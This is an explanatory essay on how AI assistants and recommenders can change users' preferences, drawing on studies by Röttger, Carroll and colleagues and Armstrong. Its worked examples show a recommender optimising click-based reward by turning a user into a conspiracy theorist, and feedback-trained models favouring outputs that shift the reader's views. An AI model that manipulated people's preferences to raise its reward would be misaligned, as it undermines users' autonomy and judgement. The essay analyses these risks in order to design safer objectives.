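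Warnings can reduce an AI's influence in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of views on economic policy that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. These people knew what to resist because the AI was openly arguing with them.

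Whether people endorse an AI's text can also depend on the question they are asked. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions, and then to edit an AI's version until it reflected what they thought. People preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases, but in only just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

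Readers thought the writers' opinions were 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when the AI had helped write the paragraphs. When asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their politics seem more extreme, the writers gave an average rating of 35 out of 100. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to do this. The warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

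So people endorsed the text, but there was one effect of it they didn't endorse. They may have thought the clearer writing was worth that effect, or assumed that the warning didn't apply to their own paragraph. The warning was general, and nobody showed the writers how readers had interpreted their paragraphs. A fairer test for Ruth would be to show her an email she sent a client before she used the assistant beside a recent one, and ask which she would rather send.

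Röttger and colleagues also trained reward models to reduce the distortions that writers objected to. This worked, but people accepted the resulting text less often. A company that trains its models on what people accept would therefore tend to bring the distortions back.

### Why anchoring is a bias and liking nuts is a taste

Suppose someone watches a film in which a character spins a wheel before buying a chocolate bar. If the wheel lands on £0.01, the viewer will pay £1 for the same bar, and if it lands on £100, they will pay £3. The viewer will also pay £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for a bar with nuts. Both details triple what the viewer will pay, yet we call the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts' effect a preference.

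Stuart Armstrong proved with Mindermann that separating people's wants from their biases requires an assumption beyond their observed behaviour, and he has used this puzzle to look for that assumption. *Three anchorings* compares three influences on the price of chocolate: an irrelevant number, a rude seller and the taste. Almost everyone agrees that the number is a bias and the taste is a preference, but people would probably disagree about the rude seller. Armstrong takes the agreement as a sign that people have similar internal models of themselves and one another, which an AI might learn to use.

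Armstrong's more detailed answer depends on how the person arrives at a price. Suppose one part of the mind works out what matters in the situation and another part puts a value on it. When the bar has nuts, the first part passes that fact to the second. After the film, the first part passes on only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth, but the number on the wheel still affects the answer. Under Armstrong's rule, a detail reflects a preference if it is relevant in the person's own model, and a bias if it changes the value without being part of the question. Armstrong accepts that a creature whose mind passed on the number but not the nuts would have a preference for high numbers and a bias about nuts.

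The rule works fairly well for suggestions. If Ruth thinks "the assistant has read all our old emails, so formal is probably right", the suggestion is among her reasons. If she would say the draft had nothing to do with her choice, but without it she would have written something else, the draft biased her.

But Armstrong acknowledges that the rule is an assumption, and we find it plausible mainly because it agrees with what we already think about wheels and nuts. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe these messages inside a person's head. We could instead ask people what influenced them, but most participants in the writing experiments got this wrong.

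The rule may also classify some real preferences as biases. Someone might enjoy a restaurant because of its soft lighting without noticing the lighting. Their model of the evening doesn't include it, but few people would call their enjoyment a mistake.

Agreement is also least likely where designers need it most. A draft that is convenient, well written and partly informative is closer to the case of the rude seller than to that of the wheel. And the rule sorts influences at a single moment, so if a year of drafts has led Ruth's own model to treat formality as important, the rule will count her formality as a preference, however she acquired it.

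### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what an AI should aim for when it can change what someone wants. The usual mathematical model of decisions, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

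A person in one cognitive state can also judge what the AI does while they are in another. For instance, Bob can say today how he feels about an AI feeding him conspiracy theories later, when he has come to believe them.

In the main example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state, or leaves him there. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows.

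| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judging each step by the preferences he has at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences when he sees it. Each later one scores 100, because his preferences have changed. Over n steps, showing conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100(n − 1), while doing nothing scores 10n. Doing nothing is better over two steps, with 20 points against 0, but showing conspiracy theories is better over three, with 100 against 30. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's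 preferences at the time.

Even if the numbers are right, concluding that converting Bob is best for him requires adding up satisfaction over time and assuming that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Another of the paper's examples makes this reasoning hard to accept. Suppose a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, they score everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and further influence gets 20. Both versions of the person would rather the AI left them alone. But over three steps, doing nothing earns the AI 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influence makes them score more generously.

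The AI could instead keep using the preferences Bob starts with, so that it doesn't try to change them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company records his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he changes his mind, it will try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

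An AI that always judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences may still change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He turns out to hate it, but the AI keeps him there, although he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences.

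### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows how each affects Bob, who starts in his original state unless noted.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | The AI converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making him easier to please |
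| Final reward | Bob's at the end | The AI converts him, even with only one step | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | The AI leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Lock-in, and outcomes like Derek's |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as he would have become without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
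| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | The AI leaves him alone | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | The AI leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of Bob's | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
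| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob's | The AI leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 points from the new Bob, while doing nothing earns 10 from the old Bob. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. Ruth likewise judges a draft after reading it, when it may already have influenced her.

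Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as inaction. Among the options that pass, it chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. Only inaction passes for Bob, but the rule sometimes allows useful influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

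Five of the eight objectives leave the original Bob alone, so Carroll and colleagues use a second case to show what is wrong with them. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but after exercising she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Any objective that uses only these scores must therefore treat the two alike, so one that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch.

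Carroll and colleagues aren't certain that the trainer should nudge Diana, because that could be paternalistic. But they conclude from the examples of Bob, Diana, Derek and others that each objective either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The examples are invented and the judgments about them are the researchers' own, though an invented example is enough to show that a rule can fail.

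One objection is that Bob and Diana differ in ways the numbers leave out. The conspiracy theories may be false, for example, and Diana may have signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues agree that a complete description would distinguish the two cases, but doubt that anyone could supply one for every situation an AI might face. That doubt is fair for an assistant that handles everything, but a mail assistant has a narrower job, and its designers could record whether a user asked for help with tone and whether a draft relied on a false claim. The example still shows that designers need to know how a user's preferences changed, as well as what they were before and after.

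### What a shorter horizon changes

Engineers sometimes hope to prevent influence by making a system consider only the near future, and this can help. A system trained to look only five steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes ten. A system may also be able to influence someone within the time it considers but gain too little from doing so in that time, as when one optimizing the real-time objective over two steps leaves Bob alone.

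Carroll and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, changing a person's preferences is the best strategy under real-time reward if the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. The proof covers simple cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that can't be undone.

But a short horizon also ignores delayed harms. A system that optimizes only for the next step always chooses clickbait, which gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon avoids it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a recommender with a longer horizon might learn that it gets even more reward by forming a habit in its users, so changing the horizon can replace one kind of influence with another.

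It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is looking. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will watch during the whole session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction depends on everything the user and the recommender do afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a recommender is retrained repeatedly and its predictions are accurate, it comes to behave like a system that plans the whole session. Similarly, a mail assistant that chose each draft by predicting whether the user would still subscribe next month would in effect plan a month ahead.

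### Earlier, later or wiser preferences

One advantage of using a person's initial preferences is that the system hasn't influenced them yet. Sometimes the person has also asked the system to honour them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she then asks for fast food, the assistant does what she wanted by refusing. But if she asks ten years after recovering, the assistant has much less reason to follow the old instruction.

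The case for using people's current preferences is that they have to live with the result, and overruling them is paternalistic. Paul and Sunstein defend a version of this view for nudges, arguing that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it, as Bob's conversion would. He proposes a stronger condition, that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions.

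Pettigrew's condition is stricter than necessary if it applies to each outcome separately. Before she saw a closer flat, the student who realised that distance mattered couldn't have approved of paying more for one, but she could have approved of seeing flats that might remind her of something she had overlooked. Asking people in advance what kinds of influence they welcome would permit many discoveries and still rule out Bob's conversion.

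For people's own decisions, Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what their different selves want. With equal weights, Bob's two selves give conspiracy theories an average of 0 and doing nothing an average of −45, so the AI should convert him. The original Bob needs about 65% of the weight to prevent this, and Bob's preferences don't determine which weights to use.

A third position is to count the preferences that people would endorse on reflection. Yudkowsky describes the ideal version as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. This position explains why a preference based on a false belief counts for less, and why a discovery counts for more than a first guess. It may also distinguish Diana from Bob. But nobody can observe a fully informed Ruth, and whoever supplies the information for her reflection can influence her conclusions.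 Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a "true" reward function, even if it exists.

### Whether a world without the influence exists

The remaining option is to use the preferences people would have developed without the system. This allows for people growing and changing without crediting the system for changes it caused. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person would have developed if the AI had always done nothing.

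Doing nothing is easy to define for a mail assistant, which can simply not draft a reply. It is harder to define for a search engine or a news feed, because some item has to come first. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Even for Ruth, turning off the assistant wouldn't remove every influence. Her colleagues would still write to her with their own assistants, and she would probably match their tone. Her employer may have a house style, and she learned what counts as polite from other people. A comparison group without the assistant can show what the assistant added to these influences, but not what Ruth would want free of influence, because nobody's preferences develop that way.

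The comparison also becomes less accurate as the assistant spreads. If half of an office gets formal drafts, the other half receives more formal emails and may become more formal too, which would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it is. Randomising whole offices would reduce this, though emails between offices would still carry some of the effect.

The path without the system isn't always better, either. Diana might stay on the couch, and a friend might convert Bob. This baseline is therefore more useful for working out what a system is responsible for than for deciding what it should aim at.

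### Choosing a target for Ruth's assistant

The right target varies with what the assistant is doing, but the way a suggestion changed Ruth's response helps determine it. If only her report has changed, and not what she wants, the target is what she would write without the draft. If she has acquired a false belief, the target is what she would want after learning the truth. If she has discovered a preference, it should replace her earlier answer.

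Deciding whether a changed preference counts is a value judgement, and it should depend on what is at stake. If Ruth now signs off with "Kind regards" because the drafts did, the assistant can follow her current preference, since she can easily change it again. If she has started agreeing to far more work, the assistant should have stronger evidence before treating that as what she wants. It could require that she approved of this kind of influence beforehand and that she still endorses the result after comparing her old replies with her new ones. If she meets only one of these conditions, the assistant can ask her before drafting a reply that accepts more work.

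This rule will sometimes hold back a change Ruth would have welcomed. It also requires the company to save dated samples of her unassisted replies from the start, along with what she said then about the kinds of help she wanted.
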